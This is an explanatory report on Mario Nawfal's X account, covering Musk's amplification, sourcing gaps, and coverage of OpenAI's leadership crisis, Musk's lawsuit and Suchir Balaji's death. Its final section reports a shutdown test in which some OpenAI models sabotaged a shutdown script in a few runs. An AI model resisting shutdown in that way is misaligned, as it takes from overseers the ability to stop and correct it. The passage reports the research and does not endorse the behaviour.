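# Mario Nawfal's posts on X about AI risk, AI capabilities and AI companies

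## Who is Mario Nawfal, and how do his posts reach so many people?

Mario Nawfal (born 1989) is a Lebanese-Australian entrepreneur whose account on X, formerly Twitter, repackages news for roughly three million followers. A team writes much of what appears under his name. A large share of the posts are about politics and war, and Nawfal also hosts shows on cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. Elon Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, has reposted or answered the account almost daily for long stretches. Musk also has AI interests, including a long dispute with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, so his frequent engagement with the account is relevant when reading its posts about AI.

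Nawfal worked in kitchen appliances and crypto before he moved into news. After a banking and finance degree at Monash University in Australia, he founded Froothie, an online appliance retailer, in 2012, according to a profile by the Australian news site Crikey (2023). His later company, International Blockchain Consulting, includes an incubator that helps young cryptocurrency ventures get started. Alongside the business, he hosted live talk shows, first on the audio app Clubhouse and then in X Spaces, which are live audio discussions that any X user can join as a listener.

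In November 2022 Musk joined a Space that Nawfal was hosting on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This appears to have been their first public contact, according to *How Elon Musk's favorite news influencer is capitalizing on his clout*, an April 2025 NPR report on Nawfal's methods. Nawfal promoted Musk's appearance heavily and gained tens of thousands of followers from it. Around the end of that year he hosted another Space, about a missile explosion in Poland near the Ukrainian border, which drew listeners with no interest in crypto. Nawfal told NPR that he then realized the format had potential well beyond crypto.

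Nawfal's following jumped in June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary group mutinied in Russia. Over two days he posted 63 times and hosted close to 30 hours of Spaces, which drew 18 million people by Crikey's figures. Musk boosted one of the posts, an unconfirmed claim, based on flight tracking of a private jet, that Vladimir Putin had fled. Musk added, "Best coverage of the situation I've seen so far is from Mario." Nawfal gained over 300,000 followers in one day, an increase of more than half, and Crikey put his total at 904,000 that week. By April 2025 he had 2.2 million. *Get live statistics and analysis of Mario Nawfal's profile on X / Twitter*, a page from the analytics service SuperX, gives the latest figure, 3 million. The page is undated but was online by May 2026.

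### How the team makes a post

Nawfal told NPR that his team writes over 100 posts a day and works around the clock. The account's profile, as SuperX reproduces it, includes the phrase "24x7 Writers Covering News". Ken Bensinger reported in the New York Times in December 2025 that Nawfal's media company, Citizen Journalism Network, had a staff of around 80, including researchers and ghostwriters. First-person posts may therefore not be in Nawfal's own words, and "Nawfal posted" is best read as "the account posted".

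The material in Nawfal's posts mostly comes from other people. During the Wagner mutiny, the posts drew on the group's own Telegram channel and other reporters' work. By 2025 the account was regularly citing Vox, Politico, Fortune, Fox News, the Guardian, the BBC and public radio stations. A writer on the team condenses the story and names the outlet but does not link to the article, so a reader who wants to check the post has to search for the article and may have to guess which one the writer meant. If the source is another X user, the writer tags that user's account.

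Condensing a story also means framing it by choosing what to stress, leave out or add. Nawfal said the style of the posts had moved from "very bland" toward more tongue in cheek, and that this had improved retention, or how well the posts hold their audience. NPR could not verify the improvement.

Researchers use the term "news broker" for an account like Nawfal's that gathers and repackages news for a large audience, usually without reporting of its own. Mert Can Bayar, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, called Nawfal "the prime example of news brokering". Bayar said brokers' advantage is speed, because they do no screening and can publish a great deal in ten minutes while a newsroom is still making calls.

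The best numbers on that advantage come from the first days of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023. Researchers at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public identified seven accounts, including Nawfal's, that dominated discussion of the war on X, and compared them with the six most followed news accounts, which belonged to CNN, the BBC, the New York Times and Reuters. The researchers collected posts with at least 500 likes that contained terms such as "Gaza", "Israel" and "Hamas", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. In three days the seven accounts drew 1.6 billion views. They averaged 872,000 views per post, compared with 376,000 for the traditional outlets, according to CTech's *X factor*.

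Dividing the total by the average gives about 1,800 posts, or roughly 90 per account per day. Much of the accounts' reach therefore came from how often they posted, though they also averaged a bit more than twice as many views per post. The likes threshold probably inflates both averages, since it excludes posts that got little attention. Bayar told NPR that Nawfal alone had more views in this period than the six leading news organizations combined, and that he was not the top influencer. Gizmodo's *Meet the ‘New Elites’ Who Control Twitter’s Israel-Hamas News* reported that some of the traditional outlets had a hundred times as many followers, and that Musk had promoted many of the seven accounts.

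These figures are all counts of the views, likes, replies or reposts that X displays for a post. A view does not mean that someone read the post or believed it.

### What X's ranking and Musk's reposts add

Leaving out links may also help a post reach more people. Bayar told NPR in 2025 that X's algorithm ranked posts with links lower, so fewer users saw them. Musk had acknowledged the reduced reach in 2024. In July 2026, however, he wrote that X had not penalized links "for over a year", according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Digital Today reported that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, has denied that any code lowers the engagement of posts with links, and has blamed low-quality posts that only repeat a headline and a link.

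Both sides may be partly right. X published its recommendation code in January 2026, and PPC Land found no rule against links in it. The system ranks posts by predicting whether users will reply to, like or repost them. It does not predict clicks on outside links. Someone who follows a link leaves X and so does not like or repost anything, and a model trained on that behavior predicts fewer reactions to posts with links. Dropping an explicit penalty would not by itself remove this effect. PPC Land reported that posts with links received 94% fewer views than comparable posts without them.

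Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Journalism Lab found a similar pattern in April 2026. Owen took the 200 most recent posts from each of 18 accounts and added up likes, comments and reposts, as quoted in Daring Fireball's *Nieman Journalism Lab* (2026). Fifteen of the accounts belonged to news publishers. The other three (Leading Report, unusual_whales and Globe Eye News) aggregate breaking news without links, much as Nawfal's team does. The traditional publishers posted many links and got little engagement, however many followers they had. Owen concluded that links hurt engagement, but the aggregators also differ from the publishers in tone and choice of story, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of links. Nawfal's account was not in the sample. His format probably suits X's ranking, but any estimate of how much it helps would be far less certain.

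NPR went through Musk's X timeline for an April 2025 report and found that he had reposted or replied to Nawfal over 1,200 times between August 2024 and early April 2025, or about five times a day. That was far more than for other popular accounts. At 100 posts a day, Nawfal's team would have produced about 24,000 posts in that period, so Musk reposted or replied to perhaps one in twenty.

About half of the posts he picked were about Musk himself, his companies or his work at the time as a White House adviser to President Trump. The rest repackaged news articles and other people's posts, sometimes with commentary. NPR's breakdown has no separate category for AI.

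According to NPR, posts that Musk interacts with often reach at least a million views. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on Nawfal's posts, but the Associated Press has measured it for other accounts, reviewing more than 20,000 posts by 11 far-right figures in six European countries. One politician's views rose from about 300,000 to nearly 10 million on days when Musk engaged with his posts, according to the AP story as carried by the Australian broadcaster 2LT. This is an example of a surge rather than an average, and Musk may tend to pick posts that are already spreading. Nawfal's results on YouTube, where he doesn't have the benefit of Musk's reposts, also suggest that Musk's engagement matters. His long interviews with presidents and prime ministers drew only thousands of views each there.

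This dependence gives Nawfal a reason to publish what Musk likes. In February 2025 Musk offered on X to fund a hard-hitting show called "69 Minutes". A month later Nawfal had made a pilot, which aired on a Sunday at 4:20pm in a nod to Musk's sense of humor. Nawfal said he was not asking Musk for the money. Asked about Musk's reposts, he said he thought Musk shared content he agreed with and that there was "nothing more to it". He later declined to comment on their communications.

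Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, told NPR that political figures saw Nawfal as a bridge to Musk and the White House. Between January 20, 2025 and NPR's report, Nawfal posted long interviews with five presidents and prime ministers and with Russia's foreign minister. He did not recall interviewing any sitting head of state before Musk took up his White House role.

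### Two posts that departed from their sources

NPR checked two of the account's posts. In one, from February 2025, Nawfal repeated a claim from an obscure, week-old post that accused the news agency Reuters of "large scale social deception". The post cited a real Defense Department contract, but the contractor was a different company with the same parent as Reuters. Musk reposted Nawfal's version within minutes, and the claim reached Trump, who repeated it the next day.

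The other post was about Trump's order that federal employees return to the office. It cited CNN and NPR and claimed that some workers "don't want to work without remote perks and desk naps". NPR reviewed both outlets' coverage of the order and found no mention of remote perks or naps. Nawfal said he could not recall the post, but that the nap line was "pretty obvious to be humorous" and "harmless".

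The joke defense is partly plausible, since few readers would believe that desk naps were a reported demand. It is less plausible for "remote perks", which reads like an ordinary if slanted summary. The whole sentence was credited to two news organizations without a link, so a reader could not easily tell which parts were reported and which were a joke.

Nawfal told NPR that vetting posts for accuracy is not his team's job. He gave the example of the war in Gaza, where he said nobody on his staff could know whether there were tunnels under a given hospital, and even a reporter on the ground would probably fail to find out. Instead, the team presents what both sides are saying. Two years earlier, he had described a somewhat stricter policy to Crikey. He said the team had a few sources it trusted, and when it used unfamiliar ones, it always stated clearly that the material was unverified and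 left the audience to decide.

Presenting both sides is a defensible policy for the hospital, particularly as Israel has mostly barred reporters from Gaza. It does little to defend the Reuters claim, because which company held a contract does not depend on whose side one takes. The policy also no longer covers politics, since Nawfal told NPR that he used to be balanced on everything but had become more supportive of the Trump administration.

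He conceded more about his interviews, in which he tends not to challenge his guests. He said that pushing back was an important part of journalism and that he was still trying to perfect it. When NPR asked why several clips had titles promising the "truth" about their subject, he said that it was not his team's place to decide what was true and that he would have the titles fixed. The staff member who wrote one of them had told him that people click on the word "truth". The titles had not changed when NPR published its story.

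X users can also correct a post or add context by writing a Community Note, which X shows under the post when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Notes take time to write and rate, but Musk passed on the Reuters claim within minutes.

### Where the money comes from

Nawfal has said that the news work serves his business. He told NPR that interviews with presidents bring "a lot of eyes" to the channel, and that those viewers may later listen to his financial or AI show. The shows have helped bring deals to his incubator, though he would not give numbers. Potential clients can choose among guest appearances, sponsorship and content collaboration. Nawfal said he accepts sponsorship only for his crypto and AI shows, not his political ones. One of the crypto shows, a Space named Crypto Town Hall, offered sponsorships and interviews that were "often for hire", according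 to Protos' *Twitter Spaces host Mario Nawfal’s dubious crypto dealings*.

Eight months after NPR's report, Bensinger reported in the New York Times that Nawfal's company sells posts by him on X, as well as "shout-outs" on his crypto show, The Roundtable. This does not strictly contradict what Nawfal told NPR, because he was speaking there about sponsorship of shows, not individual posts. But readers can't tell from a show's lack of a sponsor whether someone paid for a post.

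Nawfal has a more direct commercial interest in AI than in war or elections, because AI is one of the two subjects on which he says he accepts sponsors. His profile also describes him as an investor in more than 700 startups. These facts don't show that any particular AI post was paid for, but they are a reason to check whether an AI company he promotes is a client or an investment.

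## How did Nawfal cover OpenAI's leadership crisis, Musk's lawsuit and Suchir Balaji's death?

Of the three episodes, only Nawfal's coverage of Suchir Balaji's death can be compared with the record. Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, died in November 2024. Nawfal interviewed his mother in January 2025, and Musk reposted a clip. News coverage of OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis and Musk's lawsuit does not appear to quote any of Nawfal's posts, so their wording and engagement are unknown. Both episodes still matter because they involve Musk's interests as a litigant, a competitor of OpenAI and the owner of X.

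### Altman's dismissal and the Q* report

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired chief executive Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid" with the board, as Robison reported in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (2023). More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, and Altman returned late the following Tuesday.

X Spaces, the format that made Nawfal well known, filled up within hours. The San Francisco news site Mission Local described two, each with over 2,000 participants at any given minute, but did not identify either as Nawfal's. "Let's crowdsource news," said one co-host. Musk joined at least one Space that day and seemed to know no more than anyone else. Participants expressed a lot of shock but shared little information.

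Musk kept speculating through the week. He wrote that the public should know why the board had taken "such drastic action", according to Mollman (2023) in *Elon Musk warns 'something scared' OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*. Later he added, "Something scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam." Sutskever, a board member, had told Altman he was fired, but by then he had publicly said he regretted his part in it. The crisis was also convenient for Musk because it began just as X's biggest advertisers were leaving, as Morris (2023) noted in *Elon Musk is enjoying changing the subject to OpenAI's implosion*.

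The most alarming explanation appeared on November 23 in Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two unnamed people told Reuters that several staff researchers had written to the board to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of them said some at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced Q-Star) could be a breakthrough toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. The system could solve math problems only at a grade-school level, but this made researchers optimistic about what would follow.

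Reuters said that it had not seen the letter, that the staff who wrote it had not replied to questions, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources described the letter as one item in a longer list of grievances, which included concerns about selling advances before understanding their consequences. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged both Q* and a letter in an internal message, while a spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy.

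Others soon contradicted the report. The Peak's *OpenAI and the Case of the Mystery Letter* said a source had told The Verge that no such letter existed or played a role in Altman's exit. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Board Didn't Receive A Letter About Q* also reported a denial that the board had received one. These denials rested on anonymous sources too, so the letter's existence remained uncertain.

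Any short post about the Reuters report had to leave something out, and professional outlets dropped important caveats within a day. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, mentioned the two anonymous sources but not that Reuters hadn't seen the letter or that the board had other grievances. Singh (2023), in *Elon Musk Says OpenAI's Discovery Extremely Concerning*, mentioned the other grievances in the article, but the headline called the discovery the "Reason For Sam Altman's Exit". TweakTown's *Elon Musk tweets 'Q*Anon' after OpenAI's new Q* platform teased* went furthest, saying that OpenAI had announced Q* when the company had declined to comment to Reuters. Nawfal's team may well have dropped similar caveats, but that is a guess.

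Musk called Q* "extremely concerning" in reply to a post, but Singh and TweakTown both quoted the remark without saying whose post it was. The wording alone doesn't link the remark to Nawfal, because Musk used the same phrase in 2025 about a different interview with Balaji's mother, by the commentator Tucker Carlson, according to The American Bazaar.

Later accounts of the dismissal mostly concern Altman's honesty. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* reports that Toner described serious complaints about Altman, some backed by screenshots and documentation, and said directors had begun discussing his removal in late October. The Peak placed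 the alleged letter only days before the dismissal. If both dates are right, the letter cannot have started those discussions, though it might have added to them.

Toner had an interest in defending the decision, but several witnesses at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit also described Altman as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*. This evidence supports the reason the board gave on the first day better than the theory that a dangerous discovery forced it to act.

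### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018 and later launched a rival, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that the company had strayed from its mission to build responsible AI. OpenAI replied that Musk was lashing out after failing to make the company part of Tesla, according to Fortune (2024). In court its lawyers called the founding agreement that Musk relied on "a fiction" and argued that he wanted to help xAI catch up, Fortune (2024) reported. Musk's second suit that year added allegations of fraud, racketeering and false advertising. In October, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss that suit, according to Fortune (2024).

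In February 2025, while he was suing OpenAI, Musk led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls it, and Altman answered "No thank you" on X, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI later said in a court filing that Musk had tried to recruit Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for the bid, according to TechCentral. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to consider investigating what it called "improper and anticompetitive behavior" by Musk and his associates.

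The trial opened in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, with Musk as the first witness. He testified that he had started OpenAI as a nonprofit counterweight to Google and could have made it a for-profit company but chose not to. He said he had not objected to a small for-profit subsidiary "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", according to a CNBC summary in Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put his early investment at $38 million. He sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He also accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged breach.

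OpenAI called the case a baseless "harassment campaign". Altman accused Musk of trying to hobble the company to benefit Musk's own AI business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's other co-founders said Musk had known of the plans all along, according to PBS.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. He said he had grasped the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft.

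Both sides then gave inaccurate or incomplete accounts of the result. Musk stressed that the judge and jury had never ruled on the merits. This was true but omitted that he had lost because he sued too late. Tom's Hardware quoted OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, as saying the finding confirmed that the suit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury had decided only that the suit was late, which does not establish Musk's motive.

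Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal. The judge suggested an appeal might be difficult because the timing of the suit was a factual issue, and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to DW. xAI's separate trade secrets case against OpenAI has been dismissed twice, and in July 2026 OpenAI asked the judge to make xAI pay $1 million in legal fees, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

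Musk had a large business interest in the main case. Before the trial he had merged xAI with SpaceX, and an initial public offering was expected later that year, according to KQED's *It's Elon Musk's World. We're Just Living In It*. OpenAI was preparing its own share sale. A court order unwinding OpenAI's for-profit structure would probably have disrupted that sale and helped a competitor, whether or not Musk's complaint about the nonprofit was sincere.

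Musk also owns X, where both sides argued their case in public and where Nawfal has most of his audience. Nawfal told NPR that he wanted to be very "X exclusive" and felt "loyalty" to the platform because of the support it had given him. None of this shows that his coverage of the lawsuit was one-sided, but it does mean that a fair post about the case would give OpenAI's answer and mention that Musk runs a competitor. It is unknown whether his posts did either.

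Nawfal could have mentioned the conflict of interest briefly. Mollman mentioned Grok in half a sentence when reporting Musk's speculation about Sutskever. Most X users presumably know that Musk owns the site, but they may not think of his AI company when they read about a dispute over a charity.

### The interview with Suchir Balaji's mother

Balaji worked at OpenAI for four years, helping to gather training data for its models, and left in August 2024. That October he told the New York Times that he believed the company was violating copyright law. He died in November, aged 26. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, and police found no evidence of foul play. His parents say he was murdered. Garfinkle and Schwartz (2025) report in *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* that the parents hired their own experts and, on January 31, 2025, sued the police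 department for its full report. One of the experts told the reporters that he had worked from photographs supplied by the family and had not visited the apartment.

Nawfal interviewed Balaji's mother, Poornima Ramarao, by January 12, 2025. The fullest account is Republic World's *'He Was Not Okay With OpenAI Becoming For-Profit'* (2025), an Indian news report that leans toward the family's view. Ramarao said her son had joined OpenAI because he believed AI would help humanity. "He was very impressed with OpenAI initially because they were nonprofit," she said, linking his later concerns to the company's move away from that model. She also said he had improved ChatGPT and that OpenAI had never acknowledged his contributions.

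Other reporting partly supports her account. Three friends told Garfinkle and Schwartz that Balaji had slowly become disillusioned. One remembered him complaining that OpenAI cared too much about selling software and would not invest enough in research. He joked to several friends that AGI stood for "adjusted gross income". This fits his mother's description of a man unhappy with a commercial OpenAI, though his friends described objections to the company's priorities, not its legal form. As for the lack of recognition, OpenAI posted on January 16, after the interview, that Balaji was "a valued member of the team", but the post did not credit him with any particular work.

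It is less clear what Ramarao told Nawfal about her son's death. Republic World's article about the interview includes her allegation of murder, but the wording closely matches a post she had published on X on December 29, so the article may have combined the interview with the post. It also doesn't quote Nawfal's questions or the text of his own post, so it doesn't show whether he told his audience about the official finding.

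That omission would matter more than any failure to challenge Ramarao. Few interviewers would cross-examine a grieving mother, and Nawfal rarely pushes back on his guests. But he could have stated the medical examiner's ruling in an introduction or caption without confronting her, and his usual policy of presenting both sides would require at least that.

Musk reposted a clip of the interview with two exclamation marks. In it, Ramarao said her son was unhappy about OpenAI becoming a for-profit company. Balaji's best-known public complaint was about copyright, but the for-profit change was the subject of Musk's lawsuit, which was then before the court. The repost added a sympathetic voice to an argument Musk was making in that case. A month later, he made his bid for the nonprofit. Republic World mentioned Musk's feud with Altman but neither the lawsuit nor xAI.

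The coverage doesn't include view counts for the interview or the clip. Ramarao's December 29 post drew nearly 3 million views and a reply from Musk, "This doesn't seem like a suicide." So the family's allegation had reached a large audience, with Musk's encouragement, before Nawfal's interview. Carlson also had Ramarao on his show for more than an hour the same month, so it is hard to credit Nawfal with much of the allegation's later spread.

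Musk went further in September 2025, writing "He was murdered" hours after Carlson had questioned Altman about the case. *Elon Musk escalates feud with Sam Altman by reviving baseless conspiracy theory* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2025) reported that the claim contradicted the authorities, who had ruled out foul play after a detailed investigation.

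## How do Nawfal's posts on AI danger, job loss and AGI compare with their sources?

The wording of only one relevant post by Nawfal is available. It dates from February 2026 and plays down an AI danger by mocking a European ban on apps that make fake nude images. News coverage of AI job losses and AGI does not appear to quote him, so his posts on those subjects can't be compared with their sources. SuperX counted 279,621 posts on the account by November 2026. One post is too few to estimate an error rate, particularly as it comes from a list of popular posts rather than a random sample.

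### A post about Europe's ban on "nudification" apps

The post appeared on February 7, 2026, and LunarCrush, a service that tracks social media activity, reproduces the text. It begins, "Europe is banning AI 'nudification' apps after they took aim at Grok." These apps turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. The post quotes an earlier one, which reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data about Grok.

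The Commission did issue the order in January, after X users had got Grok to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. But an order to keep documents only preserves evidence for investigators, so it doesn't support the claim about a ban. That claim may have come from @xDaily, an account that the post tags. Nawfal's team named no law and did not say whether the ban was proposed, agreed or in force. "Is banning" could mean any of these, because EU laws usually need the approval of both the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which can take years.

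The next sentence is, "The apps are already open-source and running on every laptop with a GPU," meaning a graphics processor. This is false if taken literally, but people can download open-source image models and run them on their own computers, where a ban is hard to enforce. However, many people who would use a website or phone app would not bother to install a model.

The comment ends with a complaint about "banning something after it's already everywhere", which it calls "classic EU energy". Most readers would recognize these as opinions, but the argument is weak in Grok's case. X's users reach Grok through the company's servers, so the company can change which images Grok will make, regardless of what people run on their laptops. Regulators can also act against the app stores and websites that offer nudification tools. A ban would not stop everyone, but it could make the tools harder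 to get.

The exaggeration about laptops is probably less misleading than the comment's omissions. The comment doesn't explain why European officials had "taken aim" at Grok, and it mentions neither the images nor the people in them. Many readers would have known already, since the scandal was widely covered. Someone who hadn't heard of it would learn that the EU was slow and was going after Grok, but not what Grok had done. This framing suits Musk, whose company makes the chatbot. To the team's credit, the quoted post calls X "Elon's platform" and Grok "its AI chatbot", so readers could see whose business was involved.

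The joke here is also easier to spot than the one about "desk naps", which the account had credited to CNN and NPR, because this time the exaggeration is in the account's own voice. LunarCrush does not record Community Notes, so it is unclear whether users added one. A useful Note would have specified what stage the ban had reached.

### How much attention the post got

LunarCrush credited the post with 48,300 engagements, not views. It appears to have counted them within about a day of the post, so the final number is probably higher. The post was on a list of popular posts containing the words "on X", which happened to be in the headline it quoted.

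On the same list, a political post from an account with 20,200 followers had 245,500 engagements, about five times as many. Nawfal had 3 million followers at the time, and SuperX counted 3,978,767 by November. His large following evidently does not guarantee that a post will do well, even on a subject close to Musk.

Some of the engagement on his account may not come from people. A study by the Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, found bot-like signals in around 40% of the accounts that amplify his posts, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *CAM study shows bot-like activity in Mario Nawfal's audience*. This is a share of accounts, not of likes or reposts, and it is not specific to posts about AI. People who post very often can also look like bots. Judging whether 40% is high would require the same measurement for other accounts of this size.

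### Who made other AI warnings go viral

People other than Nawfal wrote the AI warnings that are known to have spread widely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and said that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had already said much the same thing but drawn less attention. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon had not said what people should do about the danger.

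A post about AI by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer drew 50 million views in 72 hours, according to the Substack article *Matt Shumer's Viral AI Post*. The article called the post sensationalist and misleading but said it also made points that deserved more attention.

Posts by Nawfal and six other accounts averaged 872,000 views early in the Israel-Hamas war. At that rate, it would take about 57 posts to match Shumer's total. A single summary by Nawfal's team would therefore probably have added little to the spread of a post like Shumer's, though it might have reached people who don't otherwise follow AI news. The team also publishes enough to return to a story many times in a day.

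Musk also comes across alarming AI stories through people other than Nawfal. In October 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis shared a New York Times article about Amazon's plan to automate 75% of its operations. The company aimed to replace over 600,000 jobs with robots by 2033, according to *Musk says AI, robots will replace humans, making work optional*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS. Musk replied, "AI and robots will replace all jobs." He turned one company's plan into a prediction about the whole economy and left out the target date. He has a business interest in the prediction because Tesla is developing humanoid robots.

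Musk replied with one word, "Concerning", to an AI safety meme page that had shared research from a 2025 safety test. In the test, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models a series of problems and warned them that they might receive a message saying their machine would be shut down. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, TechWiser reported. OpenAI's Codex-mini did so in 12 runs and its o4-mini in one.

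His reaction was reasonable, since a model that sometimes prevents its own shutdown is a concern even if it usually complies. But readers would need the numbers to know that o3 complied in most runs. They might also want to know that Musk had a stake in the comparison. The models that failed were all made by OpenAI, which he was suing, while his own company's Grok complied, as did the Claude and Gemini models.
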